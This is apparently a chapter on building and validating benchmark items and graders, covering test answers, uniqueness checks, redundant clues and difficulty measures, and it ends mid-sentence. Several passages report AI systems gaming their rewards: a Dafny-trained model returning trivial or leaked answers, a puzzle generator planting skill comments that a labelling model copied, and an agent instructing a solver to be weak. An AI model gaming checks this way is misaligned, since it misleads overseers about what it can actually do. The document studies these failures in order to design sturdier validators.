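A weak specification can also go unnoticed until a solver trains on it. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write verified Dafny programs, and its reward on held-out tasks rose from 0.022 to 0.581. The programs it wrote, meanwhile, became very short and changed little from one checkpoint to the next. Tan read the model's answers to five logged validation tasks and catalogued three patterns under the name "specification hacking":

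- **Trivial specification.** A task about packing cowbells into boxes required only that the result be non-negative. The model returned 0.
- **Leaked answer.** A task about the remaining area of a farm included a helper function that computed the area. The model called the helper.
- **Optimising for the build.** The reward gave partial credit for code that compiled, and the model drifted towards templates that compile whether or not they verify.

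Five tasks are too few to show how much of the gain was spurious, and Tan calls the analysis diagnostic. The solver exploited faults that were already in the items, and no generator adapted to anything. The examples are still useful for designing a validator, because the first two need different checks. The cowbell task accepts wrong answers, so submitting a few would expose it. The farm task grades correctly and rejects every wrong area, but the item contains its own solution. Only a check of what the solver can see would find that fault.

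Tan then widened the pool to 2,334 Dafny tasks and had Claude Opus 4.5 rate each one for difficulty, how faithfully the specification matched the description, and how much it gave away. Filtering on these ratings left 1,149 tasks. The source of the original training tasks lost the most, falling from 677 to 196. In a new run on the filtered tasks, held-out reward peaked at 0.247 and ended at 0.097. The drop from the first run's 0.581 suggests that the earlier reward was a poor measure of the model's skill, though closed loopholes can't explain all of it, since the filter also removed the easiest tasks and the new pool draws on other sources.

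### What each role may see

In most pipelines several models or agents share the work, and a check that depends on one model's judgement can fail because of what another model gives that model to read. One example is ACES, a system for generating varied Python puzzles, which *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes in a collection of unexpected results from machine learning. A generator received a set of target skills, such as recursion or string manipulation, and wrote a puzzle with a solution. After the code passed a correctness check, a second model read the puzzle and labelled the skills it required. The aim was to fill an archive that had a place for every combination of skills, and the labels determined where each puzzle went.

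In one ablation, the researchers started the archive with only three puzzles. The generator began to put a comment at the top of its code that listed the required skills, but the code below was simple and unrelated to them. The labelling model copied the list. Most of the archive filled up, and the system appeared to produce a wide range of sophisticated puzzles. The researchers fixed this by showing the labelling model the code without the comments.

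Dharna and colleagues say the generator learned to do this, which may be right, but the anecdote alone doesn't establish it. A model that is given a list of skills and writes code will often restate the list in a comment, whether or not another model will read it. To settle the question, someone would have to count such comments in puzzles written without a labelling model. The fix works either way, because the label no longer depends on the generator's description of its own puzzle.

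In *CUA-GYM*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) apply the same principle to who writes the grader. Their pipeline makes training tasks for agents that operate desktop and web software. For each task, one agent writes a script that creates the starting state and another script that creates the finished state. A different agent writes the grader. They argue that if one agent did both jobs, the grader would tend to re-check the steps of the construction script instead of checking whether the task was done.

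The separation is enforced by the software, and neither agent can override it:

| Material | Agent that builds the states | Agent that writes the grader |
|---|---|---|
| Task description and context | Reads | Reads |
| Setup scripts and working folder | Writes | No access |
| State of the two virtual machines | Reads | Reads |
| Grader code | No access | Writes |
| Review of each round | Reads | Writes |

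A task goes forward when both setup scripts run without error, the grader scores the finished state exactly 1 and the starting state exactly 0, and the grader's code contains none of six forbidden patterns. The patterns include setting a "verified" flag without computing anything, returning a fixed score along the success path, and giving credit merely because a file exists. The agents have up to five rounds to meet these conditions.

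Requiring the starting state to score 0 rules out an empty task, which an agent could pass by doing nothing. But checking only the starting and finished states can miss a grader that is too lenient. Suppose the task is to highlight the cells in a column that fall below the average. A grader that looks for any highlighted cell gives the starting state 0 and the finished state 1, but it also gives full marks to an agent that highlights the whole column. Agreement between the two agents doesn't prove the grader is correct either, because the agent that builds the states revises its scripts in response to the reviews and could make the finished state match a mistaken grader.

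Wang and colleagues then apply two more filters, a vote by several language models and trial runs by a strong agent. These removed about 4,400 of the roughly 36,500 tasks that had met all five conditions, or 12%. Their evidence that the separation itself helps is indirect. They report that training on the tasks didn't show the instability that exploitable rewards tend to cause, but they don't compare it with a version in which one agent does both jobs. They also acknowledge that overly loose checks can survive.

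*OpenComputer* restricts information earlier. Its generator proposes tasks from a user's goals before seeing which checks exist. If an existing check covers the intended result, the task then goes ahead. If the software exposes the relevant state but no check reads it yet, the pipeline writes a new check.

Each check in *OpenComputer* has its own tests against the real application, with cases that should pass and cases that should fail. In a second round of testing, a strong agent attempts about 15 fairly easy tasks per application. A language model judges the outcome from the record of the run, and the pipeline compares that judgement with the automatic check's result. When the automatic check is at fault, an agent may revise the check but not the recorded run, the goal or the expected outcome, because changing the task would otherwise be the easiest way to remove a disagreement.

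Its reward for a run is the fraction of checks that pass, and its tasks have about seven checks on average. If two of seven checks already hold in the starting state, an agent that does nothing earns 29%. CUA-GYM's rule that the starting state must score exactly 0 would prevent this.

Solvers, like graders, need to be separate from the agent that writes the items. An agent that writes both an item and the solver's instructions can make the item look hard by telling the solver to be weak, as one agent did.

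### Graders that reject every correct answer

A builder who keeps adding conditions to block empty answers can end up with a grader that nothing passes. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens when agents write the graders. They gave 19 models the instructions and environment for 222 agent tasks and asked for a program that accepts every valid solution and rejects every invalid one. They then ran the programs on a total of 4,993 hidden solutions, including unusual but correct ones, ordinary mistakes and deliberate attacks on the grader.

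Every model's graders were better at rejecting invalid solutions than at accepting valid ones. Depending on the model, they rejected between 79.2% and 96.3% of invalid solutions and accepted between 21.1% and 70.2% of valid ones. GPT-6 Astra had the best overall result, with 94.6% of invalid solutions rejected and 67.4% of valid ones accepted.

Graders that rejected everything caused 88% to 96% of the wrongful rejections in the records that Yin and colleagues analysed for nine models. In a separate batch, about a third of GPT-6 Astra's graders rejected everything. Such a grader gets a perfect score when tested only with wrong answers. On tasks judged by the final state of an environment, GPT-5.6 Sol's graders rejected every attack but accepted only 23% of the valid solutions.

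The causes were often small. In one banking task, the grader rejected any solution that used a tool outside a permitted list. The list omitted a read-only query that the task allowed, so the grader rejected all nine valid solutions for using it. In a shopping task, the grader identified office products by keywords that did not include headphones.

The agents could test their graders before submitting them, and Yin and colleagues examined 16 faulty graders to find out why this had not helped. In eight cases, the agent had tested only correct solutions that the faulty condition happened to allow. In the other eight, it had never seen a correct solution pass but submitted the grader anyway. Yin and colleagues chose these cases to explain known failures, so the even split doesn't show how common each cause is. Raising GPT-6 Astra's reasoning effort from low to high hardly changed its overall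 score, although on the 127 tasks that involved code or environment states, it used up its allowance of 20 test executions 77 times instead of four.

If an item whose grader rejects valid solutions goes into the benchmark, no solver passes it and it looks extremely hard. If the pipeline first requires the grader to accept a known solution, it discards the item, and the finished set gets easier. Across the 19 models, graders accepted 79.2% of valid solutions on tasks that compare a few tool calls, 40.2% on code tasks and 27.7% on tasks judged by environment state. This filter would therefore discard a much larger share of the elaborate tasks than of the simple ones, because of faults in the graders rather than in the tasks.

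### Test answers to run against every item

Both errors show up if the pipeline runs a small set of known answers through each item's grader before accepting the item. Four kinds are enough to start with:

| Test answer | Required result | What a failure reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Empty: no output, or an environment left untouched | Rejected, with a score of zero | The grader gives credit for the starting state or for missing output |
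| Constant: the same output for every input, such as 0, "not found" or an empty list | Rejected | The conditions are too weak to require any work |
| Deliberately wrong: a plausible near miss | Rejected | The grader detects an attempt but not a correct result |
| Several correct answers, reached or written in different ways | All accepted | The grader imposes conditions that the task does not |

The correct answers should go first, because a grader that rejects everything, or that crashes and reports the crash as a failure, gives the required result on the other three rows. For the same reason, the pipeline should record a crash or a timeout as "no result", not as a rejection.

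**The empty answer** is worth running as a check because established benchmarks have failed it. When Yin and colleagues screened their source tasks, they found three in SWE-bench Verified where a change that did nothing could pass, because the grader awarded full credit when its count of tests was zero. They also dropped 35 tasks from Terminal-Bench because the grader counted skipped tests as passes. For some items, the request is impossible and the right response may be to change nothing. Such an item should require the solver to state that the request is impossible, so that a correct refusal differs from an empty answer.

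**The constant answer** catches the cowbell task and the search program that never finds anything. A yes-or-no question should be tested with a constant "yes" and a constant "no", and both should fail. The item therefore needs at least one input for which the answer is yes and one for which it is no.

**The wrong answers** expose a faulty grader if it accepts at least one of them. If the grader would accept a share p of plausible wrong answers, the chance that k independently chosen ones expose it is 1 − (1 − p)^k. When p is 25%, one wrong answer exposes the fault 25% of the time and ten expose it 94% of the time. When p is 5%, ten expose it only 40% of the time. Huang and colleagues use about 12 per program, which should catch most very weak graders but will miss those with subtle faults. Near misses are more useful than random values because almost any grader rejects nonsense. For the sorting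 task, good choices are a list with its duplicates removed, a list in descending order and a list with one number changed.

**The correct answers** should differ in whatever the task leaves open, such as the method, the order of steps or the format. Yin and colleagues used about six variants per task besides the reference solution, some with cosmetic changes and others with a different implementation or path. If the item should have only one correct answer, the variants can differ only in how they express or compute it, and the pipeline needs a separate check that no other answer is correct.

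Whoever writes these answers should work from the task description without seeing the grader. Otherwise the answers will tend to share the grader's assumptions, as the agents' own tests did in VerifierBench. It also makes sense to withhold some answers from the generator. If the generator sees them all and revises the grader until it scores each one correctly, the grader may work only on those answers.

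Mutation testing is a standard way to find out whether the test answers are too weak. The builder deletes or loosens one condition in the grader and runs the answers again. If no result changes, none of the answers tests that condition. Yin and colleagues made 1,410 such changes to the graders of their 222 tasks, and kept a task only if its test answers detected every change to its grader. The answers also had to expose three dummy graders: one that accepts everything, one that rejects everything and one that accepts only the reference solution.

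The four kinds of answer don't catch a leak like the one in the farm task, where the grader works properly. To catch one, a builder could add an attempt that uses only material in the item, such as a call to each helper function it supplies. If one of those calls passes, the item contains its own solution.

The pipeline should return a failed item without changing the difficulty set in its brief. The three grid items from the domino example show the limits of the procedure. The item whose answer is a single covering fails because its grader rejects a second valid covering. The item whose answer is the number of coverings passes once its program is right. The item whose answer is the number of free squares also passes, because its grader rejects a blank, a constant 0 and a count that is off by one, and accepts the right number from any program that computes it.

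## Requiring one correct answer without giving it away

A builder can repair the domino item that asks for a single covering by writing a grader that checks any covering against the rules, or by changing the item so that only one covering is correct, for example by placing some of the dominoes in advance. The second repair imposes a uniqueness constraint, which requires an item to have exactly one correct answer. The grader then only has to compare an answer with the stored one. But the solver has fewer dominoes left to place, and an item with every domino already placed also meets the constraint.

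### Searching for a second solution

To test for uniqueness, a solver finds one solution, adds a condition that rules it out, and searches again. If it finds a second solution, the item is ambiguous and the search can stop, because one extra solution is enough to make the grading wrong. If it exhausts the possibilities without finding another, the item has exactly one answer. A timeout should again count as "no result", because treating it as a pass would admit ambiguous items and treating it as a failure would discard the items that take longest to search.

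Ambiguity is easy to miss without an automated check for it. *SymStep* (2026), which tests models' step-by-step reasoning on logic-grid puzzles, ran such a check and found that two puzzles in the original collection each had two valid solutions.

The choice of solver affects which items a builder can feasibly test. *Taming the Search Space* (Zandomeneghi, Findling and Kurz, 2026) compared solvers on Binairo, a puzzle in which the player fills a grid with zeros and ones under rules about balance and repetition. On grids from 8×8 to 26×26, with a limit of five seconds per puzzle, a general-purpose logic solver solved every puzzle, while the best purpose-built search program solved 48.4%. A builder who used the slower program would lose many of the harder grids to timeouts.

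A cheaper test uses constraint propagation, which keeps a list of possible values for each unknown and strikes out any value that a clue rules out, repeating until nothing changes. *BeyondBench* (2025) generates logic-grid puzzles by adding constraints until one solution remains, and then counts that solution as unique only if propagation reduces every list to a single value. A solvable puzzle that passes this test does have just one solution. A puzzle that fails may have just one as well, as these three clues show:

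- A or B is guilty, or both are.
- If B is guilty, so is A.
- A and B are not both guilty.

The only solution is that A is guilty and B is innocent. But no single clue determines whether either suspect is guilty, so a propagator that processes the clues one at a time eliminates no possibilities. A person would solve the puzzle by supposing that B is guilty, which makes A guilty too and contradicts the third clue. A uniqueness test based on this kind of propagation would reject this puzzle and others that require reasoning by cases, so the accepted puzzles would be easier.

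### Three runners and two pairs of clues

A list of clues allows only the solutions that every clue on it allows. If S(C) is the set of solutions that the clues C allow, adding a clue c gives:

S(C and c) = S(C) ∩ S(c)

Adding a clue to a puzzle never increases the number of answers that fit. A generator whose puzzle has too many solutions can therefore keep adding clues that are true of the intended answer until only that answer fits. The easiest way to do this is to state parts of the answer in the clues.

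Suppose three runners, A, B and C, finish a race without ties, and a puzzle asks for their order. One pair of clues, "A was first" and "B was second", states two positions directly. Another pair, "B was neither first nor last" and "A beat C", requires some inference. The table lists the six possible orders and the clues that allow each one.

| Order | A was first | B was second | B was neither first nor last | A beat C |
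|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| ACB | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| BAC | No | No | No | Yes |
| BCA | No | No | No | No |
| CAB | No | No | No | No |
| CBA | No | Yes | Yes | No |

Each pair leaves only ABC, so both puzzles pass a uniqueness test.

A stricter validator might also reject redundant clues, meaning clues whose removal still leaves only one solution. Neither pair has a redundant clue. In the direct pair, deleting "A was first" leaves ABC and CBA, and deleting "B was second" leaves ABC and ACB. In the inferential pair, deleting "B was neither first nor last" leaves three orders, and deleting "A beat C" leaves two. Both puzzles therefore pass the redundancy test, even though a solver can copy two of the three positions from the direct clues.

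The test does catch padding. If the generator adds "C was last" to the direct pair, deleting any one of the three clues still leaves ABC as the only possible order, so the test flags all three. The validator has to delete one clue and then retest, because deleting all three would make all six orders possible. Both remaining clues are then necessary, but they still state two of the positions.

A validator can tell the two pairs apart by counting how many clues a question needs. "Who won?" needs only one clue from the direct pair but both from the inferential pair. "Who came last?" needs two clues from either pair, so the direct pair can support an easy question as well as a harder one.

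Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, use this fact to build matched questions. They wrote two questions for each of 12 zebra puzzles, in which the solver works out from a list of clues who lives in which house, who owns which pet and so on. For each question they chose a wrong answer, and a constraint solver computed the fewest clues needed to refute it. The easier question in each pair needed one clue and the harder one needed 4, 8, 12 or 16. Both questions share a clue list, so a test for uniqueness or redundancy would give the same verdict on both. (The runners puzzle is too small for this measure, since a single clue refutes any wrong position in either version.)

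The study tested whether models give in to a user who insists on the wrong answer. Eight models with reasoning turned off ended up adopting it in 6.4% of conversations on the easier questions and 29.7% on the harder ones. These figures measure concessions rather than solve rates, but Yang and colleagues found that most concessions on the harder questions came from models that couldn't reliably solve them. But refutation depth doesn't make a question hard for every solver. GPT-5.6-Luna solved 24.4% of the harder questions with reasoning off and 98.1% at its maximum reasoning setting.

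### Why difficulty does not simply fall as clues are added

Research on constraint problems suggests that extra clues do not always make a puzzle easier, so a builder may not be able to control difficulty just by limiting the number of clues. *Where the Really Hard Problems Are* (Cheeseman, Kanefsky and Taylor, 1991) studies several such problems, including graph colouring, in which a solver must give each node of a network one of a few colours. Each link is a constraint that requires the two nodes it joins to have different colours.

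With few links, there are many valid colourings and a search soon finds one. With many links, there is usually no valid colouring, and a search can show this quickly because its attempts fail early. If a valid colouring does exist, it is easy to find because the alternatives fail early. The hardest networks lie in between, near the point where the chance that a valid colouring exists drops from almost one to almost zero. There, many attempts look right until they are nearly complete. Cheeseman and colleagues found the same peak in difficulty when they generated only networks that had a valid colouring. Mitchell, Selman and Levesque (1992), in *Hard and Easy Distributions of SAT Problems*, found a similar pattern in random logical formulas whose clauses each join three variables or their negations with "or". These formulas were hardest at about 4.3 clauses per variable.

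Mammen and Hogg (1997), in *A New Look at the Easy-Hard-Easy Pattern of Combinatorial Search Difficulty*, give an example small enough to calculate. It has 10 variables with three possible values each, so there are 3^10 = 59,049 complete assignments. Each constraint forbids one pair of values for one pair of variables, and there are 405 such pairs to choose from. A complete assignment uses 45 of them, one for each pair of variables, so it survives only if all m constraints come from the other 360. With m constraints chosen at random, the expected number of solutions is:

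3^10 × C(360, m) / C(405, m)

Here C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m things from n. The expected number falls to one at about 83 constraints, and the search cost in their experiment peaked at about 85.

The usual explanation is that extra constraints have two opposing effects. They remove solutions, which makes search harder, and they cut off bad attempts sooner, which makes it easier. In puzzles with exactly one solution, only the second effect should remain, so search should get steadily easier as constraints are added. Mammen and Hogg tested this by holding the number of solutions constant, in some cases at one. The peak in difficulty remained for some of the more sophisticated search methods but disappeared for other methods.

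They suggest that the amount of search a problem needs depends partly on the size of its smallest group of contradictory constraints, and they found that the two correlate in problems that have no solution. The refutation count of Yang and colleagues is closely related, since a wrong answer and the clues that refute it form a contradictory group. The correlation therefore gives some independent support for using that count to choose questions. The peak is only a tendency, because Gent and Walsh (1994) found logical formulas in the supposedly easy region that are far harder to solve than typical ones at the peak.

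These experiments compare different problems with different numbers of constraints, so they don't show that adding a true clue to a puzzle that already has one solution makes it harder. A solver that could ignore the extra clue would do just as well as without it, but language models don't always ignore useless clues. Bruun and Smart (2025), in *MultiZebraLogic*, added five irrelevant statements, such as unrelated facts, to zebra puzzles about four Danish open sandwiches with five attributes each. The share that o3-mini solved fell by about 15 percentage points, with a standard error of 7. A redundancy test would delete all five statements and make the puzzle easier for that model. Whether a builder should keep them depends on whether the benchmark is meant to test the ability to ignore distractions.

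### How puzzle generators reach a single answer

Some generators start with no clues and add them. Bruun and Smart's generator picks a random solution, then proposes random clues that are true of it, keeping a clue only if it reduces the number of possible solutions. When one solution remains, the generator deletes each clue in turn and restores it only if the puzzle now has more than one solution. It adds the irrelevant statements separately.

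The researchers acknowledge that this procedure favours informative clues. For example, "X is not between Y and Z, and all three are different" is more common in the finished puzzles than "X is not Y", because it contains the same information and more. The generator is an ordinary program that cannot learn, so the preference comes entirely from selection. This preference does not necessarily make the puzzles trivial, and the researchers found no clear pattern linking types of clue to o3-mini's accuracy. Users can set how often the program proposes each type, so a builder who wanted less informative clues could have it propose them more often.

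Other generators start with the full answer and remove parts of it. *Knowledge Transfer Between Simple Discrete Worlds* (Gangloff and Hůla, 2026) uses 6×6 Sudoku-style grids with two to four extra rules. The program blanks one cell at a time, undoing any removal that allows a second solution, until it reaches a target number of blanks. Zandomeneghi and colleagues make their Binairo puzzles in much the same way.

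Removal suits a builder worried about trivial items because the puzzle has one solution at every stage and each step gives the solver less information. Stopping early can still leave a trivial puzzle, since a grid with a single blank cell also passes the uniqueness test. A minimum number of blanks prevents that extreme case, although Gangloff and Hůla call the number of given cells only a coarse proxy for difficulty. A unique puzzle can also demand less than its designer intended. Gangloff and Hůla trained a baseline model without telling it the extra rules, and it still completed 61% of new puzzles from familiar rule sets, so the given cells often carried enough information to make up for the missing rules.

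A third approach repairs ambiguous puzzles. In Hitori, the player blacks out cells in a grid of numbers so that no number appears twice among the white cells of any row or column. Two black cells may not share a side, and the white cells must stay connected. Zandomeneghi and colleagues' generator fills a grid and looks for several solutions. If two solutions differ in only two cells, it changes a nearby number to create a duplicate that forces one of the two solutions. It can also repair some three-cell differences, but it abandons any grid whose remaining ambiguities are more complicated.

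Both steps could make the set easier, because repairs give the solver extra forced moves and the abandoned grids are those in which distant cells interact. But Zandomeneghi and colleagues don't compare the difficulty of grids before and after repair, so the size of any effect is unknown. It would be simple to measure by giving the same solvers both the repaired grids and those that needed no repair.

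### Testing whether a rule matters

A pipeline can also accept items with several correct answers, as long as its grader checks answers against the rules. *WITNESS* (Ning, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this for puzzles in which an agent draws a path across a grid and has to discover hidden rules about which paths are valid. Its pipeline, WitnessForge, turns a rule described in words into a 20-level game. For each level, a program lists every path from start to goal that doesn't cross itself and finds all the valid ones.

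WitnessForge then applies a version of the redundancy test to the rule itself. It removes the rule and requires more paths to become valid. If the valid paths stay the same, a solver could pass the level without knowing the rule exists. The pipeline also discards rules that amount to a check on path length.

A rule could pass this test by excluding a single path out of thousands, and almost any path would still solve the level. Several further requirements guard against this:

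- The shortest solution takes at least five actions.
- Simple strategies that ignore the rule, such as heading greedily for the goal, never succeed.
- Random play succeeds with a probability of at most 0.004, or one in 250.

Together, the automatic filters rejected 97% of the candidate levels, mostly because random play could solve them or because they had too many solutions. 760 levels survived, which implies roughly 25,000 candidates. But only five of the 42 candidate rules failed, so a generator can have a sound rule and still write mostly levels that don't require it.

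The finished games are hard. The best of 18 models, Fable-5, solved 24% of the levels in the private test games. Telling Opus-5 the rules of eight public games raised its score for efficient play on their first five levels from 59.9 to 97.8, so most of that model's difficulty on those levels came from discovering the rules, as intended. Four of the eight games combine rules from the video game that inspired the benchmark, so this result is only partly evidence about the rules that WitnessForge generated.

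Other benchmarks can use the same kind of baseline to find items that need no understanding of the rules. *Mind the Gap Between Spatial Reasoning and Acting!* (Kaesberg, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a shortest-path program that ignores most of the rules solved 6.4% of 500 similar puzzles. Random moves solved 2.4%, and the best language model solved 16.0%. Removing the puzzles that the program solves would make scores on the rest easier to interpret.

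### Hiding names in search questions

The same conflict arises in questions that an agent has to answer by searching the web. Generators often make these questions harder by replacing names with vague descriptions, which may fit more than one person or thing. For example, a generator might describe Alan Turing as a mathematician who studied at an old English university, took a doctorate in the United States in the 1930s and worked on breaking the Enigma cipher. That description also fits Shaun Wylie, who studied at Oxford, took his doctorate at Princeton and worked with Turing on Enigma.

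Adding "was born in London" rules out Wylie, who was born in Oxford. So does adding "proposed a test of whether machines can think". Either addition would satisfy a uniqueness check that covered only these two candidates. But the second identifies Turing by itself, so a solver can answer with one search and ignore the rest of the question.

*Open Data Synthesis for Deep Research* (Xia, Luo and colleagues, 2025) calls a question underdetermined if several answers satisfy all its constraints, and overdetermined if one constraint, or a small group of them, is enough to identify the answer. To avoid overdetermination, Xia, Luo and colleagues choose constraints so that no constraint's set of candidates lies inside another's. This would exclude the clue about thinking machines, because its only candidate, Turing, also belongs to every other clue's set.

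This remedy does not catch every redundant constraint. Suppose each of three constraints matches Turing and one other person, a different one each time. No constraint's set of matches lies inside another's, but any two constraints identify Turing, so the third is redundant. Deleting constraints one at a time would reveal this. On the open web, though, nobody can list everyone who satisfies a description, so a pipeline has to estimate these sets through searches.

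Zhu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Marco DeepResearch*, present a search agent that they trained partly on automatically written questions, and they use an adversarial loop to make the answers unique. One of their two pipelines picks an answer from a network of linked facts, collects its attributes and finds intermediate facts that lead to it. Three roles then work on the question:

1. The Generator chooses two or three vague constraints that are true of the answer.
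2. The Attacker searches for a counterexample, meaning something else that satisfies all the constraints.
3. If the Attacker finds one, the Analyzer adds one or more constraints to rule it out, and the Attacker tries again.

The loop ends when the Attacker finds nothing and the question has enough constraints, or after ten rounds. The pipeline then writes the question in ordinary language, checks it for leaked names and drops it if a frontier model can answer it without searching.

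Zhu and colleagues argue that the loop converges because every new constraint removes some counterexamples. That argument covers only the counterexamples the Attacker finds, so an obscure alternative answer could survive. Repeating the last search would catch more of these, although searches by the same model are unlikely to be fully independent.

The loop could make questions harder or easier. A constraint that is vague on its own, such as a birthplace, forces the solver to combine several pieces of evidence, but a highly specific one gives the solver a good search term. The Analyzer's task in the loop is to supply constraints that distinguish the answer from its rivals, and the most specific ones do that best. Ten rounds would also add at least ten constraints, any of which might be specific enough to give the answer away. The final filter might not catch this, because it removes questions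 that a model can answer from memory, not those it can answer with a single search.

Zhu and colleagues don't report difficulty round by round, so they can't show which effect is larger. The same agent answered 29.0% of their finished questions and 51.7% of an open-source collection, so their questions are harder. Wrong answers are unlikely to explain the gap, because fewer than ten of 100 manually reviewed samples had a clear mismatch between question and answer. Even if one question in ten were faulty and unanswerable, the agent would have answered only about 32% of the sound ones. But the comparison covers questions from both of their pipelines after all filtering, so it provides little evidence about the loop itself.

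They did test the loop's effect on training, using the same number of questions with and without it. The trained agent's scores rose by 1.3 to 2.3 percentage points on three search benchmarks and fell by 0.4 on a fourth. The small gains could come from having fewer ambiguous questions, even if the loop didn't change the difficulty.

To test whether the added constraints make the question easier, a builder could save the question after each round and have the same agent attempt every version. If a version is still ambiguous, any answer that fits should count as correct, since otherwise the early rounds would look harder than they are. If later versions take fewer searches, the Analyzer could consider only the constraints that rule out the known counterexamples and choose the one that, on its own, fits the most other candidates. In the Turing question, it would add the birthplace rather than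 the test for thinking machines.

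## Telling real difficulty from apparent difficulty

False difficulty is a low solve rate caused by ambiguity, a wrong reference answer, tedium or size rather than by the skill the item should test. A solve rate doesn't show why solvers failed, so the domino item with only one stored covering looks harder than the one that asks for the number of coverings. A builder who adds a difficulty check to keep out trivial items must also watch for falsely difficult ones, because a generator can often write them with less effort than hard ones.

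### Five measures of difficulty

| Measure | Cost per item | What it misses | How a generator could inflate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or number of steps | Almost nothing | Whether the extra steps need any thought | Enlarge the input or chain together routine steps |
| Effort of a conventional solver | Usually seconds of computing, sometimes an hour | Insights that make the search unnecessary, and the difficulty of reading the problem | Choose problems that suit the solver badly |
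| Solve rate of a panel of models | Cents to dollars | Why the attempts failed | Store a wrong answer, leave the statement ambiguous or demand very long answers |
| A model judge's rating | One short call | Obstacles that appear only during an attempt | Add technical vocabulary or claims of difficulty |
| Human experts | Hours of skilled work | Differences between what people and models find hard | Write long, specialised statements that few experts can check |

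Size is the easiest of these to inflate. Multiplying two 40-digit numbers by hand takes about 1,600 single-digit multiplications, compared with four for two-digit numbers, but the method is the same. Similarly, counting the free squares in a grid takes longer when the grid has a million squares, but it still doesn't require dynamic programming. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) describes a stricter measure, the minimum number of computational steps needed to solve a problem. Padding the problem statement wouldn't raise this minimum, but a longer input often would, and nobody knows the minimum for most problems.

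The effort of a conventional solver, such as a program that searches for solutions to logical formulas, reflects at least some of a problem's structure, but it can be a poor guide to what a reader finds hard. A person sees at once that 30 pigeons won't fit into 29 holes with one pigeon to a hole, but for many standard solvers the time needed to prove this grows exponentially with the number of pigeons. A pipeline that used solver effort as a training reward could produce many disguised versions of this same easy problem.

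Testing items on a panel of models measures performance directly, but it costs more. *MathConstraint* (Pati, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on combinatorial puzzles, and one attempt by each of six frontier models cost about $0.99 per puzzle in total. One attempt per model gives only a rough estimate, and even eight attempts by one model leave a standard error of about 18 percentage points when the true solve rate is 50%. Item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, makes better use of the results by estimating the difficulty of every item and the ability of every solver together. But if no model solves an item, the results alone can't show whether it is hard or broken.

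Model judges cost little to run, but their ratings are only moderately accurate. Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?*, asked models to sort questions from a college admission test into easy, medium and hard. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement with the test's own labels and 1 is perfect agreement, the best prompted model, GPT-4.1, reached 0.578. A much smaller model trained on labelled questions reached 0.625. All the prompted models struggled to recognise hard questions, and GPT-5.4 tended to underestimate difficulty. These labels describe difficulty for students, so models may be better at judging what other models find hard. An item's text can also influence the judge, as when the labelling model in ACES copied the list of skills from the generator's comments.

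Human ratings are expensive and match model performance only loosely. For competition mathematics, *RIDE* (2025) reports a correlation of about 0.34 between human difficulty ratings and models' error rates. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) finds better agreement on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems with human-assigned levels, where difficulty estimated from models' answers generally rises with the human level. Some groups of problems break this pattern, and the estimates vary more at the harder levels. Trying items out on real test-takers gives more reliable data about how difficult people find them, but the review can take several months or even a year, according to Wang and colleagues.

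### Why MathConstraint's hard set is harder but solver time barely predicts failure

MathConstraint covers puzzles such as colouring a graph or placing queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another. A conventional solver determines whether each puzzle has a solution. The model must supply a valid solution or correctly state that none exists. The difficulty settings are ranges for quantities such as the number of vertices in a graph. Pati and colleagues made an easy set of 266 puzzles, then made a hard set of 329 by raising the ranges and using more types of puzzle.

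Without tools, the six frontier models solved between 72.6% and 87.6% of the easy set and between 18.5% and 66.9% of the hard set. The conventional solver's median time also rose, from 0.20 seconds on the easy set to 2.52 seconds on the hard set. Within the hard set, however, the logarithm of solver time had a correlation of only −0.15 with how often models solved a puzzle and accounted for about 2% of the variation.

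Both results can hold because each set mixes different types of puzzle. The following figures are invented:

| Type of puzzle | Easy set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|
| Graphs | 1 second, 95% solved | 20 seconds, 60% solved |
| Number sequences | 0.1 seconds, 65% solved | 2 seconds, 25% solved |

For both types, the larger puzzles take the solver 20 times as long, and the models fail them more often. But within the hard set, the models do better on the graphs than on the sequences, even though the graphs take the solver longer. If the graphs and sequences each vary in size, the slower puzzles within each type will be harder for the models. The two patterns then offset each other, and the overall correlation between solver time and model failure can be near zero.

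The real hard set has a similar split, between puzzles from two software libraries. The twelve models in the full study solved an average of 61.1% of the puzzles from the graph library and 29.0% of those from the other. Differences this large could easily hide a link between solver time and difficulty within each type. A builder can therefore raise the ranges to make a harder set, but shouldn't use solver time to pick its hardest puzzles.

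The wider ranges also don't account for the whole fall in scores. The graph library supplied 59% of the easy set but only 31% of the hard one. If the six frontier models had kept their easy-set solve rates for each library, the different mix of libraries alone would have lowered their average from about 82% to 73%. Their actual average on the hard set was 44%.

The pipeline also admitted a puzzle to the hard set only if at least one of the six models failed it. A filter like this can lower scores a great deal on its own. If 60% of the easy puzzles had been solved by all six models, removing those puzzles would have lowered the models' average score to 54% without changing any range. To measure the effect of the ranges alone, a builder would have to keep the mix of types fixed and test the models on the puzzles before filtering.

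Many failures had as much to do with output limits as with combinatorial reasoning. GPT-5.5 reached its output limit on 55 of the 109 puzzles it failed, and Claude Opus 4.7 on 128 of 189. Guessing also affected the scores. A program that always answers "no solution" would score 30.7% on the hard set, beating three of the twelve models. The open model gpt-oss-120b scored 39.5%, the same as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but it got 95% of the impossible puzzles right and only 15% of the solvable ones. Most of its successes may therefore come from a tendency to answer "no solution".

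### Why unsolved items are often wrong

Suppose a generator writes 1,000 items, 50 of which have wrong reference answers. A panel of models attempts them all, and the builder keeps only the items where no model matches the reference answer. If no model reproduces the wrong answers, all 50 faulty items stay. If the panel also fails on 5% of the 950 valid items, another 47 or 48 stay. About 98 items remain, and 51% of them have wrong reference answers, compared with 5% before the selection.

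Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, gives the general formula:

θ = πc / f

Here π is the share of items that are wrong before selection, c is the share of wrong items that survive selection, f is the share of all items that survive, and θ is the share of survivors that are wrong. In the example, θ is 0.05 × 1 / 0.0975, or about 0.51.

A stronger panel makes the result worse. It solves more of the valid items, while the wrong ones remain:

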